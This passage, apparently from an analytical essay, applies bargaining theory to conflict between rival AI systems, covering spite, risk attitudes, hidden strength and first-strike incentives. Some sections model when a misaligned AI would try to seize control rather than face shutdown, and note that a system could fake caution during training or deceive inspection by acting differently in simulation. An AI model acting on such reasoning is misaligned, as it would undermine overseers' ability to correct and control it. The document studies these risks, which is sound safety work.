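Biologists have studied a similar pressure. In the model of bacterial competition in *Spite versus Cheats*, selection favours spite most when competitors are mostly local and the spiteful strain is neither rare nor dominant. But Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020) argue in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite* that much of what was called spite in earlier models was selfishness, because an animal that harms others indiscriminately in a small population benefits from having weaker competitors. In their models,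 true spite evolves only if the harm falls on those less genetically similar to the attacker.

This matters for AI because a ranked tournament rewards a system for harming rivals when the harm improves its rank. The system might learn to harm rivals only while it is being ranked, or it might come to value their losses for their own sake. Either way, it would earn the same reward during training. In the maze experiments described earlier, values from the first stage of training survived a second stage, so an early preference for harming rivals could persist too. Nobody has shown this for spite in a frontier model.

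Spite could also develop because it makes a threat more believable, as when A's spite raised its minimum to 0.55. Macé and colleagues note that, in evolutionary theory, selection doesn't favour such preferences if others can't observe them. Training many opaque systems together would therefore create less of this pressure towards spite than training systems that can read one another's intentions.

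An unforgiving strategy could survive training because nothing tests it. Suppose agents learn to cooperate under a "grim trigger", a strategy of punishing forever after a single betrayal. If the threat works, no agent betrays another, so they never carry it out. Macé and colleagues point out that training would then never penalise them for punishing too harshly. Clifton cites another model, in which a minority of unforgiving bargainers can persist in a population if behaving more rationally has a disadvantage.

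Hostility to outsiders may have a separate origin. In 2007 Choi and Bowles modeled how generosity within groups and aggression between them could evolve together. Populations in the model alternate between peaceful periods, dominated by tolerant but selfish individuals, and warlike periods, dominated by individuals generous to their own group and hostile to others. Böhm and colleagues report that most scholars now find the model implausible as an account of genetic evolution, partly because of its added assumptions. It may still describe how preferences change within a lifetime or over a few generations.

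Böhm and colleagues tested part of this account on 193 fans of two rival German football clubs. Each fan could keep money or put it into a pool that benefited their own side and harmed the other. Fans who were more altruistic towards individuals contributed more, as did fans who more strongly favoured their own group. Training teams of AI agents against each other could reward both traits. The resulting system might cooperate well with its own copies but badly with a rival developer's system, and testing it only with copies would not reveal this.

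Finally, AI systems learn from people, who sometimes act out of spite, harming others even when this also harms themselves. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* describes spite as rare in animals but surprisingly common in humans. A system trained to imitate people might copy it, and a system trained to infer what people want might wrongly infer spite. Human negotiators often think their interests are more opposed than they are, and Clifton warns that an AI could mistake this error for a wish to harm the other side.

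### What experiments on AI agents have found

Few studies have directly tested AI agents for spite. *neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues, 2025) asked eight language models to choose between ways of allocating points to themselves and a peer. Llama-4-Maverick sometimes gave up points of its own to impose large losses on the peer. In one exchange, a Qwen model gave up four points to reduce the score of an opponent that had just made an aggressive move. Mistral's model cooperated throughout.

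Some milder choices in the experiment also suggest concern about rank. GPT-5-mini chose an option worth 4 points to itself and 2 to its peer over one worth 5 and 7, explaining that the latter would leave it comparatively worse off. The researchers list this as an example of non-envious reasoning. Yet a system that consistently chose this way would have to value each point its peer lost at more than a fifth of a point of its own, since it gave up 1 point to deny the peer 5. If A and B valued each other's war damage at exactly a fifth of its size, their range would shrink from 0.2 to 0.16. However, the prompts described the task as a competitive evaluation, so the models may have been trying to do what they thought it required.

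*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested punishment by bystanders. An observer with 10 points saw someone divide 30 points with another person, and could spend up to 9 points to wipe out the divider's earnings. The study compared 4,068 agents, built from four language models with assigned personas, with 1,159 people. The models punished more often than people did and were less sensitive to the number of points required. They began punishing heavily as soon as the split moved from 15–15 to 16–14. The game was anonymous and played only once, so deterrence can't easily explain this. If A behaved the same way, it might reject a slightly unfair offer however much it would lose in a war. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, behaved more like people, and all four models are now old.

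Other results are evidence against a general desire for revenge. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), agents could pay to punish others after seeing what each had contributed to a common fund. They sometimes punished the most generous contributors, but this pattern changed with model size and prompt wording. Being punished in one round was almost uncorrelated with punishing others in the next.

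*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) provides the most extensive evidence on group hostility. It tested fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models in about 4,400 small societies. Agents in arbitrarily named groups shared points for ten rounds, then chose how much to keep and how much to give to members of each group. They mostly copied what they had seen. Favouritism almost disappeared when everyone had shared equally, and the fifteen OpenAI models favoured the other group when their own group had done so. GPT-6 Astra split points evenly in 590 of 592 replies after ordinary play, but strongly favoured its own group after reading an invented history in which both groups had favoured their own members. A system that looks peaceful among peaceful agents could therefore start favouring its own group when the agents around it favour theirs.

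Chen also found lasting grudges against individuals. After two named members of an agent's own group had mistreated it for five rounds, the stronger models still gave those members about 0 of 10 points fifteen rounds later, even when the members had apologised or returned what they took. This resembles unforgivingness, but refusing to reward someone is much milder than accepting a loss to hurt them.

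A better test would let an agent secretly give up some of its own resources to destroy a rival's, with no ranking, no past wrong and no later meeting. None of these experiments combined those conditions. Until one does, an assessor should treat moderate spite as possible, which would narrow the bargaining range, and look closely at whether developers trained either system by ranking it against its rivals.

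## Find out how each system values gambles

The calculations so far have used war's average payoff, but the winner takes whatever the fighting leaves of the stock, and the loser may get nothing. Two systems facing the same odds and damage can therefore disagree about whether a settlement is better than war if they differ in how much more they value a large share than a small one.

### How attitudes to risk change the bargaining range

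Suppose A and B are equally likely to win, and war destroys a fifth of the stock. (In the running example each side lost 0.1 whatever the result. Here the loser ends up with exactly nothing, which keeps the arithmetic simple.) Each side then has an even chance of getting 0.8 and an even chance of getting 0. To compare this with a settlement, an assessor needs the *certainty equivalent*, the sure share that a system would value exactly as much as the gamble:

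1. If value is proportional to the share, war is worth half of 0.8, so the certainty equivalent is 0.4.
2. If value rises as the square root of the share, winning is worth √0.8, or about 0.89. Half of that is 0.45, which is the value of a sure share of 0.2.
3. If value rises as the square of the share, winning is worth 0.64. Half of that is 0.32, which is the value of a sure share of about 0.57.

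| Attitude of both systems | Value rises as | War is worth a sure | Settlements both prefer to war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | Square root of the share | 0.20 | A gets between 0.20 and 0.80 |
| Risk-neutral | The share itself | 0.40 | A gets between 0.40 and 0.60 |
| Risk-seeking | Square of the share | 0.57 | None |

Two risk-seeking systems with even odds of winning would each hold out for 0.57 of the stock, so no split would satisfy both. The range of acceptable splits disappears once value rises as roughly the share to the power of 1.5, so the curve doesn't have to be as steep as a square. The range can also disappear when the odds are uneven. If A would win with probability 0.6, as before, A would hold out for about 0.62 and B for about 0.51.

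Conflict is less likely when only one system is risk-seeking than when both are. If A is risk-seeking and B is risk-neutral, they can still agree on any share for A between 0.57 and 0.60. If B is risk-averse, the upper limit rises to 0.80. However, B gets a smaller share if it is risk-averse and the two systems settle in the middle of the range. Two risk-neutral systems would split the stock evenly, but a risk-neutral A and a risk-averse B have a range of 0.40 to 0.80, so A would get 0.6. B therefore has a reason to hide its risk aversion.

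Risk aversion also does much less to prevent arms spending than to prevent war. In economists' standard model of a contest, each side's chance of winning equals its share of total arms spending. Suppose each side starts with 1 unit of resources and the prize is worth 1 unit. Two risk-neutral sides each spend 0.25 in equilibrium, while two risk-averse sides that value resources by their square root each spend about 0.24. Spending leaves a risk-averse side poorer if it loses but also makes losing less likely, and these two effects nearly cancel out.

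### Lotteries and indivisible prizes

Risk-seeking systems would do better to gamble on a fair draw for the undamaged stock than on war. The draw gives each system an even chance of winning 1, while war gives each an even chance of winning 0.8. The risk-seeking pair values the draw at 0.5, war at 0.32 and an even split at 0.25, so both would agree to the draw.

However, as with the lotteries discussed earlier, the loser can still attack, which here is worth 0.32 to it. Letting the loser keep a share doesn't solve this, because the side with less holds at most 0.5 and each side needs 0.57 to prefer peace. Risk-seeking therefore leads to war only if nothing makes the loser honour the draw.

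One solution is for the draw to also change each system's chance of winning a war. Suppose each system hands over most of its weapons before learning the result, and only the winner gets its weapons back. The loser keeps 0.2 of the stock, which is worth 0.04 to it, while a war is worth 0.64 multiplied by its new chance of winning. The loser would stay peaceful if that chance were below about 6%.

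An indivisible prize, such as a single machine that only one system can use, causes the same difficulty even for systems that dislike risk. Their attitude to risk would hardly affect whether they preferred drawing lots to war, since any system prefers an even chance of an intact machine to an even chance of a damaged one. Their attitude would matter if the winner paid the loser to stay away and stopped paying if the loser attacked. The payments would have to be worth more than 0.4 to deter a risk-neutral loser, but only more than 0.2 to deter one with square-root values.

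### Which attitude a misaligned system might have

In *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, Shulman (2010) wrote that an AI's willingness to attack depends on what it expects from cooperation, successful aggression and failure. If these are worth c, s and f, the system prefers to fight when its chance of winning is more than (c − f)/(s − f). The table applies this to invented examples in which a system would get 0.8 of the stock by winning and nothing by losing.

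| Goal | Peace on offer | Value of peace | Value of winning | Fights if its chance of winning is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no use for more than 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | Never fights |
| Square root of the share | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 79% |
| Proportional to the share | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 63% |
| Square of the share | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 39% |
| Needs at least 0.75 to succeed | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
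| Proportional to the share | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 6% |

Goals that saturate are the most reassuring. Shulman's later conference abstract, *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, goes further, arguing that many different goals lead to risk aversion over resources, with only a narrow class of exceptions. Such systems would accept credible offers of cooperation unless they were very likely to win. The argument is plausible for a system that uses its best opportunities first and gets less from each further unit of resources. But the exceptions include some very simple goals. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal from the research organisation Forethought, describes an AI that can turn each extra unit of resources into one extra paperclip. If it wants as many paperclips as possible on average and has an even chance of taking over the universe, only an offer of more than half the universe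 would dissuade it from trying.

How a system values a gamble also depends on the amount at stake. A goal that saturates only at a million times the disputed resources is practically linear within the dispute. A system can be nearly risk-neutral over small amounts and very cautious over large ones. In one of Forethought's examples, an AI is roughly indifferent between a sure $1,000 and an even chance of $2,001, yet would give up an even chance of taking over the universe for a 51% chance of about $3.94 million.

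Goals that need nearly everything are the most dangerous kind in the table. A system that wanted to ensure no rival could ever interfere with its work might count any lasting division as failure, and so treat a divisible stock as indivisible. But such a system may also have a reason to avoid destructive wars. If it needed 0.9 of the stock and war left only 0.8, it would gain nothing by winning.

A weak system can seem to like risk when it simply has little to lose. Forethought notes that a misaligned AI that openly started making paperclips would soon face modification or shutdown, so rebelling could be its only real hope, even if the rebellion might fail. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* models a similar case. Its AI earns 1 unit of reward per step, values each step 1% less than the one before, and faces a 1% chance of shutdown at every step.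 Staying under human control is worth about 50 units, while seizing control is worth 99 before subtracting the cost of the fight. The model assumes that the attempt succeeds. If failure were possible and left the AI with nothing, the AI would need at least a 51% chance of success for the attempt to be worthwhile. If the chance of shutdown were 10% per step, staying would be worth only about 9 units, and a chance of about 9% would be enough.

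This AI is risk-neutral throughout, so its makers could reduce its incentive to fight by offering it a better future without war, as well as by making it more cautious. An assessor should also check whether war with the rival would remove the danger to the AI. If B's makers were about to replace it, for example, defeating A might not save B.

### Proposals to make AI systems risk-averse

Forethought recommends training AI systems to value resources according to the formula u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), where w is the system's wealth in dollars and α sets how cautious it is. Under this formula, which has *constant absolute risk aversion*, the system's choices between gambles don't change as it gets richer. Because u can never exceed 1, even the universe is worth only slightly more to the system than a modest sum. With α at 0.01, an AI with a 50% chance of taking over would rather cooperate in return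 for a 51% chance of about $394.

The proposal is meant to let people pay misaligned systems not to rebel, but the same reasoning applies to rivals. Suppose A and B could split the stock evenly, though the split might collapse and leave one side with nothing. Alternatively, they could fight a war that destroys a fifth of the stock and gives each an even chance of winning the rest. To accept the split, a risk-neutral system would need to be 80% sure of keeping its half, and a system with square-root values would need to be 63% sure. For still more cautious systems the figure approaches 50%, their chance of winning the war, but never drops below it. Risk aversion therefore makes an unreliable peace more acceptable, but it won't restrain a system that thinks it is more likely to win a war than to keep its share.

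Too much caution creates another problem. Forethought points out that an extremely risk-averse AI might prefer a 99% chance of stealing $10 to a 51% chance of earning $394. Between rivals, that could mean frequent low-risk sabotage instead of war. A cautious AI might also attack to make the future more predictable, but Forethought concludes that slightly larger payments would easily outweigh this motive. That seems less certain when the unpredictability comes from a rival AI that is still growing.

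Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tested whether a written description of a cautious character could produce this attitude. They wrote first-person statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid" and trained four open models to behave as they would with the description in their prompts. Training used open-ended situations, while the main test used menus of gambles with stated probabilities. The trained models were competitive with models trained directly on such menus. When the test format changed, the best-trained version of each Qwen model made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46–57% for the models trained on menus. The Gemma models learned the character more readily but had no such advantage in the changed formats.

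One side effect was that the larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question designed to test its exact degree of risk aversion. Another was that all four models became more inclined to favour immediate rewards, which could make a system give less weight to the future benefits of peace, but also to what it might gain by conquest. The largest model had only 31 billion parameters, and the money was hypothetical.

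*Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) reports that agents trained to be cautious about their partners' behaviour worked better with partners they had never met, including in debates between language models. In simpler games, this caution could increase shared rewards and reduce free-riding. But these tasks were collaborative, and the same caution might not stop rivals from fighting.

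It is unknown whether caution learned from small gambles would survive a real chance to take over. Forethought reports that it carried over substantially, but imperfectly, to hypothetical choices with astronomical stakes. A system with large ambitions could also fake caution throughout training and gamble afterwards. Forethought hopes to instil risk aversion before a system is able to do this, but nobody can yet predict which a system would learn first.

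### Do not read the attitude off stated caution

Current models mostly look neutral or cautious when researchers offer them gambles. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models tend to be closer to risk-neutral, apparently because they calculate the average payoff and choose accordingly. But four frontier models became more cautious as the stakes rose. Offered a gamble with even odds of paying half or one and a half times its average payoff, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would give up about 5% of the average for certainty when the average was $10, and about 15% when it was $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol went from zero to about 8%. A system that valued payoffs by their square root would give up about 7%, so if these answers carried over to war, two models that answered this way would have a wide bargaining range.

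A system's measured attitude to gambles may not carry over to other settings. When the prize was the freedom to make decisions without human review, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash turned down a guaranteed 34 decisions in every 100 for an even chance of 80 or 10, because the gamble averaged 45. Opus 5 refused the same gamble even when the guaranteed option was only 14. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that answers about lotteries might not predict what models do as agents. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) gives more encouraging evidence of consistency and places current models within a narrow part of the human range, although a model that is consistent in a test may have learned how to answer tests.

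A system's description of its own caution is even weaker evidence. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) altered the internal activity of four small open models, then gave them personality questionnaires and two games in which continuing to play could lose them their winnings. Changes based on descriptions of risk-taking people shifted the models' self-descriptions in 31 of 40 comparisons and their play in none of 40. Changes based on the models' own past choices shifted their play every time but barely affected their self-descriptions. Combining the two kinds of change could make a model describe itself as more cautious while it took more risks.

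*Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Fish, Sosa and Murthy, 2026) found that, among the 29 models whose answers were coherent enough to analyse, questionnaire scores predicted how risky a model's advice to people would be, while choices between lotteries did not. This result may not carry over to war, because a model risks nothing by giving advice. Most Anthropic models also looked relatively tolerant of risk on the questionnaire but relatively averse to it in lotteries with large prizes, so an assessor's conclusion would depend on the test used. What a system's goal requires and what it would have without fighting are better evidence of whether it would gamble on war than its answers about risk.

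## Check what each side can hide about its strength and resolve

Even if A and B both prefer some settlement to war, A may not know which settlements B would accept. The calculations so far assumed that A knows B would lose 0.1 by going to war. In practice, A might have to guess how much B would lose and how likely B is to win. Facts about a party's strength or resolve that its rival doesn't know are called *private information*. An assessor needs to know what each system could hide, how much the hidden facts would change the terms, and whether a system could prove them.

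### Why A might knowingly risk a war

Suppose B would lose either 0 or 0.3 by fighting, and only B knows which. The loss is 0 if B is tough, with hidden copies of itself elsewhere, and 0.3 if B is fragile, with everything it has in one data centre. A still wins with probability 0.6, still loses 0.1 by fighting, and can make one take-it-or-leave-it offer.

1. War is worth 0.4 to a tough B and 0.1 to a fragile one.
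2. If A offers 0.4, either type accepts and A keeps 0.6. (B accepts when it is indifferent.)
3. If A offers 0.1, a fragile B accepts and A keeps 0.9. A tough B fights, which is worth 0.5 to A.
4. If q is the chance that B is tough, the low offer is worth 0.9(1 − q) + 0.5q to A. This is more than 0.6 whenever q is below 75%.

| Chance that B is tough | Low offer is worth | High offer is worth | A offers | Risk of war |
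|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.1 | 20% |
| 40% | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.1 | 40% |
| 70% | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.1 | 70% |
| 80% | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.4 | 0% |

At 40%, A rationally accepts a 40% risk of war because the low offer is worth 0.14 more to it on average. War can therefore break out even though A and B agree throughout about who would probably win.

An assessor who relies on averages can miss this risk. If B is tough with probability two-thirds, its expected cost of war is 0.1, as in the original example. Using that average, the assessor would find a bargaining range of 0.5 to 0.7 and overlook a 67% risk of war.

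A is more cautious when it would lose more by fighting. With a loss of 0.6 instead of 0.1, A would make the low offer only if the chance that B is tough were below a third.

### Why A can't simply ask

A could ask B what war would cost it. But a fragile B would get 0.4 instead of 0.1 if A believed it was tough, so it would give the same answer as a tough one. A would learn nothing and make the same offer as before. This is why Fearon's explanation requires a motive to mislead as well as private information. Without that motive, rivals who want to avoid fighting could share what they know.

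In July 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate military measures against Serbia. This was true, but German leaders knew that Russia had a reason to say it even if it were false. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

A party may also want to look weaker than it is. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. Fearon notes that the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had told them this, and that explaining how Japan planned to win could have ruined the plan.

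Actions can be more convincing than words if a bluffer wouldn't copy them. Suppose A would give 0.45 to a B it knew was tough and 0.2 to one it knew was fragile. B could try to prove its toughness by doing something that might start a war, such as disabling some of A's computers. But a fragile B would copy this unless it carried at least a 71% chance of war. If only a tough B took that chance, the overall risk of war would fall from 40% to about 29%. Fearon warns that such signals can also increase the risk. Political leaders can make a threat believable by staking their standing at home on it, but an AI system that answers to nobody can't.

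Having other rivals gives B a further reason to fight. If C is watching, a fragile B might refuse A's low offer to keep C from learning how much war would hurt B. The fighting would gradually reveal what each side had hidden.

### Hidden strength is harder to settle than hidden costs

The 40% risk depends on A being able to make one final offer. Leventoglu and Tarar (2008) point out that many models produce the same choice between accepting the first offer and going to war, even though the models allow counteroffers. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, therefore looked for results that hold under any bargaining procedure.

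They found that if only the costs of war are hidden, some procedure can always keep the peace. For example, an arbitrator could propose splitting the stock 0.6/0.4, to match each side's known chance of winning. Both types of B would accept, and neither could gain by bluffing because the terms don't depend on B's costs. However, A has a reason to refuse arbitration, because it expects 0.74 from its own low offer when B has a 40% chance of being tough.

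Hidden strength is more dangerous. Suppose the strongest version of A that might exist would expect to win with probability 0.75, and the strongest version of B with probability 0.5. These probabilities add up to 1.25, which exceeds 1 by more than the total cost of war, 0.2. Fey and Ramsay's result then implies that no procedure can guarantee peace if either side can reject a settlement and fight. The result applies to parties that can make claims about their strength but can't prove them.

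### What AI systems could hide

An AI system could hide an ability that its developers haven't released, copies of itself, or a flaw it has found in its rival's software. Each is hard to prove without losing some of the advantage it gives. Demonstrating a new ability helps the rival prepare for it, and showing where copies are running tells the rival where to attack. Disclosing a software flaw loses even more, because the rival can fix it.

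Another difficulty, described in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026), is that an agent may be able to hide an ability but not fake one it lacks. A successful demonstration is therefore much better evidence than a failed test. B could prove that it has a copy in a second data centre, but it would struggle to prove that it has none in a third.

Goldstein gives seven reasons why it would be hard to predict the winner of a war between AI and humanity. Five also apply to two AI systems:

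- Benchmark scores don't translate into a chance of victory.
- The fighting might be mostly digital, and there is little record of such wars.
- The two sides have never fought before.
- Nobody can easily work out an AI system's strategy from its internal workings.
- AI systems can behave unexpectedly in situations unlike their training.

The other two reasons matter less between two AI systems. Goldstein notes that a weapon that harms humans might do nothing to an AI, and that AI systems make decisions much faster than humans. Two AI systems would be more alike in what can harm them and how fast they decide.

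Uncertainty about who would win doesn't by itself lead to war. If A and B both estimate A's chance of winning at 0.6, the bargaining range is as wide as before. Goldstein expects humans and AI to disagree partly because they would analyse evidence differently, and partly because many people would assume an AI could never be more than a docile servant. The first reason is weaker for two AI systems that learned from similar data, and the second hardly applies.

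Goldstein's argument about bluffing applies better here. If A is sure that B's chance of winning is between 0.35 and 0.45, a successful bluff by B can't change the terms by much more than 0.1. If B's chance could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.7, a bluff could change them by 0.6. An assessor should therefore estimate the range of strengths each system could plausibly claim, as well as its most likely strength.

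### When the possibility of proof reveals everything

Suppose B can prove to A how much a war would harm B, and that doing so has no other disadvantage. A tough B provides the proof, and A offers it slightly more than 0.4. If B provides no proof, A infers that B is fragile and offers 0.1. With many types, the toughest provides proof first, and the next toughest follows to avoid being mistaken for a weaker type. This continues until only the most fragile type is left, which has nothing to gain from providing proof. Economists call this *unravelling*.

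Unravelling prevents the war, but A gets almost all the benefit. If there is a 40% chance that B is tough, A's average payoff rises from 0.74 to just under 0.78. B gets almost what it would have got anyway, so a tough B could fight instead if providing proof reduced its payoff even slightly.

Being able to prove its strength sometimes makes a party worse off. If there is an 80% chance that B is tough and B can't prove it, A would offer 0.4 to either type and there would be no war. If a tough B can prove its strength and does, a fragile B gets only 0.1 instead of 0.4. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) gives a similar example, in which an AI helper can prove that a defender is strong. This makes the defender worse off on average, because the helper can't credibly promise to stay silent when the defender is strong.

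Unreliable proof can even cause a war. Suppose a tough B can prove its toughness only half the time, and does so whenever it can. If A starts out 80% sure that B is tough and then sees no proof, its confidence falls to two-thirds. A switches to the low offer, and the overall risk of war rises from zero to 40%. If A had started out only 40% sure, the same chance of proof would have cut the risk to 20%.

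Clifton's warning that better coordination could make things worse before improving them therefore applies to disclosure too. *Who Should Know What?* (2026), a study of AI agents bargaining with different information, notes that information can benefit one agent without improving the joint outcome.

### Revealing strength without exposing a weakness

Unravelling can fail if a party can't prove its strength without also exposing a weakness. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) describes a country whose army may be weak or strong, and which has a weak point in one of two places. Its rival would gain by attacking the weak point but lose more by attacking the other place, so it doesn't guess. Inspectors sent to assess the army would also find the weak point, so a strong country keeps them out. If the rival then thinks the country is probably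 weak, it makes a low offer, and the strong country fights.

B is in a similar position if its toughness comes from hidden copies. Suppose showing them to A would let A destroy some of them, a loss to B of 0.05. B would get about 0.35 by proving its toughness and 0.4 by fighting, so it keeps the copies hidden.

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose solving this by making disclosure conditional on an agreement. B would show A its copies only if A had already bound itself to leave them alone and to give B 0.45 if they existed. A tough B would then get 0.45 instead of 0.4, and A would keep 0.55 instead of the 0.5 it expects from war. If B could prove that the copies existed without revealing where they were, it wouldn't need these conditions.

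DiGiovanni and Clifton extend the earlier theorem about conditional commitments to parties that have private information and can also make their disclosures conditional. Any achievable outcome, including one that wastes nothing, can then occur in equilibrium if it gives each party at least as much as it could get while the others punished it. A party that refuses the deal is punished and doesn't learn the others' private information.

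A's program might wait to see whether B's will disclose, while B's waits for A's. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023), the published version of the work, solves this with a program that has a small chance of disclosing and cooperating unconditionally, and otherwise cooperates only if the other program does. This makes the program slightly exploitable: if the small chance is 1% and nobody can get more than the whole stock, a cheat could gain at most about 0.02.

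The theorem is strong evidence that hidden information need not cause war between systems with these abilities. But it doesn't show that A and B would choose the same peaceful outcome, and it assumes that they can make binding commitments. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay about states racing to build superhuman AI, treats commitment problems as a bigger risk than private information. If that is also true of rival AI systems, they could be unable to use conditional disclosure when they most need it.

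### Why disclosure could still fail

The first obstacle is that AI systems are opaque. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that a neural network's commitments may be implicit in its parameters, and that separately trained systems might not understand each other's commitments unless their developers deliberately coordinate. Rival developers may have little reason to do so. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) also objects that revealing a model's source code may be impractical. If B reveals its code, A might learn B's secrets from it without revealing any of its own.

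DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that A and B could put copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies would inspect each other and report only what the two sides had agreed to disclose. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete everything inside. Both sides would need to trust the box and have time to build it.

B could also put a doctored copy in the box. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that a party has to show that the code it shared governs its behaviour, and *Conditional Recall* (2025) adds that a party might change its code after the inspection. A program that knows it is in a simulation could also cooperate there and defect in reality, so DiGiovanni and Clifton's design hides from the programs whether they are being simulated. Hiding this from a highly capable AI system might be much harder. Deception has already appeared in experiments cited by *Policy-Conditioned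 Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), in which language-model agents playing games with visible code behaved both deceptively and cooperatively.

A copy is also weak evidence about anything outside itself. If B is fragile, it could give its copy false memories of backups, and even an accurate inspection of the copy would then support the false claim. A would have to check the backups themselves, which could again show it where to attack. An assessor should therefore ask which facts would change the terms of a settlement, and whether the rival could verify each one without gaining a military advantage.

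## Check whether attacking first or attacking early pays

A and B might fight even if they could verify everything that matters about each other, because neither could rely on the other to keep a settlement. Powell argues that such commitment problems usually come from a large, rapid shift in relative strength. Such a shift could lead A and B to fight in two ways. One of them might gain so much from a surprise attack that it won't risk letting the other move first. Or one might expect its rival to grow stronger, and prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

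### How large a first-strike advantage rules out peace

The *first-strike advantage* is the gain in the chance of winning that comes from attacking before the rival does. In the calculations so far, A's chance was the same whoever attacked first. Suppose now that A would win with probability 0.75 if it struck first and 0.45 if B did, while 0.6 still applies if they attack at the same time. Fearon works out whether any division would be stable as follows:

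1. Striking first is worth 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.65 to A, so A keeps the peace only if its share is more than 0.65.
2. Striking first is worth 0.55 − 0.1 = 0.45 to B, so B keeps the peace only if A's share is less than 0.55.
3. No share is both above 0.65 and below 0.55.

If A wins with probability p_f when it strikes first and p_s when B does, a stable division exists only if p_f − p_s is less than c_A + c_B, the two sides' combined losses from fighting. Here p_f − p_s is 0.30 and c_A + c_B is 0.20, so no division is stable. The table shows what happens if they agree on the 0.6/0.4 split anyway.

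| | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 0.60, B gets 0.40 | A gets 0.35, B gets 0.45 |
| A attacks | A gets 0.65, B gets 0.15 | A gets 0.50, B gets 0.30 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 0.5 and 0.3. Both would prefer the split, but neither can trust the other to honour it. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would each like to shoot the other in the back, but would both choose a truce over a gunfight. Meeting repeatedly doesn't help, because the victim of a successful ambush can't retaliate.

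Powell describes this as a shift in power that negotiation itself causes. If A negotiates instead of attacking, B can strike first, and A's chance of winning could fall from 0.75 to 0.45.

Fearon thinks that first-strike advantages this large are rare. European leaders in July 1914 held extreme views about the value of attacking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then, and they began to worry about a first strike only late in the crisis. This example is only partly reassuring, because two AI systems with newly invented weapons would have no comparable record of peace. A smaller advantage still narrows the range of stable divisions, which makes other obstacles more dangerous. If A's chance of winning were 0.66 when it attacked first and 0.54 when B did, for example, the range would be 0.56–0.64, and a small misjudgement of B's strength could lead A to demand too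 much.

An assessor should also check what people mean by saying that a technology favours attack. If attacking only takes fewer resources than defending, the range of divisions both sides prefer to fighting shrinks but can't disappear, because attacking still uses some resources. If the technology makes total victory and total defeat more likely and a stalemate less likely, cautious parties may be less willing to fight. Only better odds for the side that attacks first can rule out every stable division.

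### How fear of an attack can cause one

If A's chance of winning is 0.66 when it attacks first and 0.54 when B does, A would get 0.56 by attacking a peaceful B, less than the 0.6 it already has. But if B is going to attack, A gets 0.5 by attacking too and only 0.44 by holding back. Each side therefore does best by doing what it expects the other to do, as in the Stag Hunt described earlier. Under the 0.6/0.4 split, attacking is better for either side if it thinks the other is more than 40% likely to attack. If the chances were 0.69 and 0.51, that threshold would be only 10%.

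The economist Thomas Schelling, who studied nuclear strategy, suggested in 1960 that a "reciprocal fear of surprise attack" could prevent rational parties from coordinating on peace. Suppose the threshold is 10% and A thinks there is a 12% chance that B is the kind of system that attacks regardless. A then attacks, and even a peaceful B would foresee this and attack too, so war is certain. If A's estimate were 8%, A and a peaceful B would both hold back.

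Fearon finds it far-fetched that two states would fail to solve a pure coordination problem by talking, and notes Powell's argument that rational adversaries wouldn't experience Schelling's spiral. In the example, the spiral starts only because A can't rule out that B is aggressive. Evidence about B's intentions could therefore stop it, if A has time to examine the evidence.

AI systems might not have that time. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that automated warfare could leave states less time to decide in a crisis, and that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make them quick to attack. A false alarm could raise A's suspicion from 8% to 12% as easily as a real threat could. But fast decisions could also reduce the first-strike advantage if they let B respond before A's attack had done much damage. The effect depends on whether an attack takes less time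 than detecting and answering it. Crisis simulations can test whether actual AI agents rush to attack under this kind of pressure.

### When the rival is about to become stronger

In a *preventive war*, one side attacks now because it expects its rival to be stronger later. Suppose the disputed stock produces benefits every year. This year's benefits are worth 1, and all later benefits together are worth 9 today. A war would decide who gets everything from then on, and would cost each side a tenth of the total. A's chance of winning is 0.6 this year but will fall to 0.3 next year and stay there. (As before, the numbers are illustrative.)

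1. If A fights now, it can expect 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5.
2. If A waits, it gets at most 1 this year, and only if B concedes everything.
3. From next year, war would be worth 0.3 × 9 − 0.9 = 1.8 to A. If B makes the later offers, it will concede no more than this, so A gets at most 2.8 in total by waiting.
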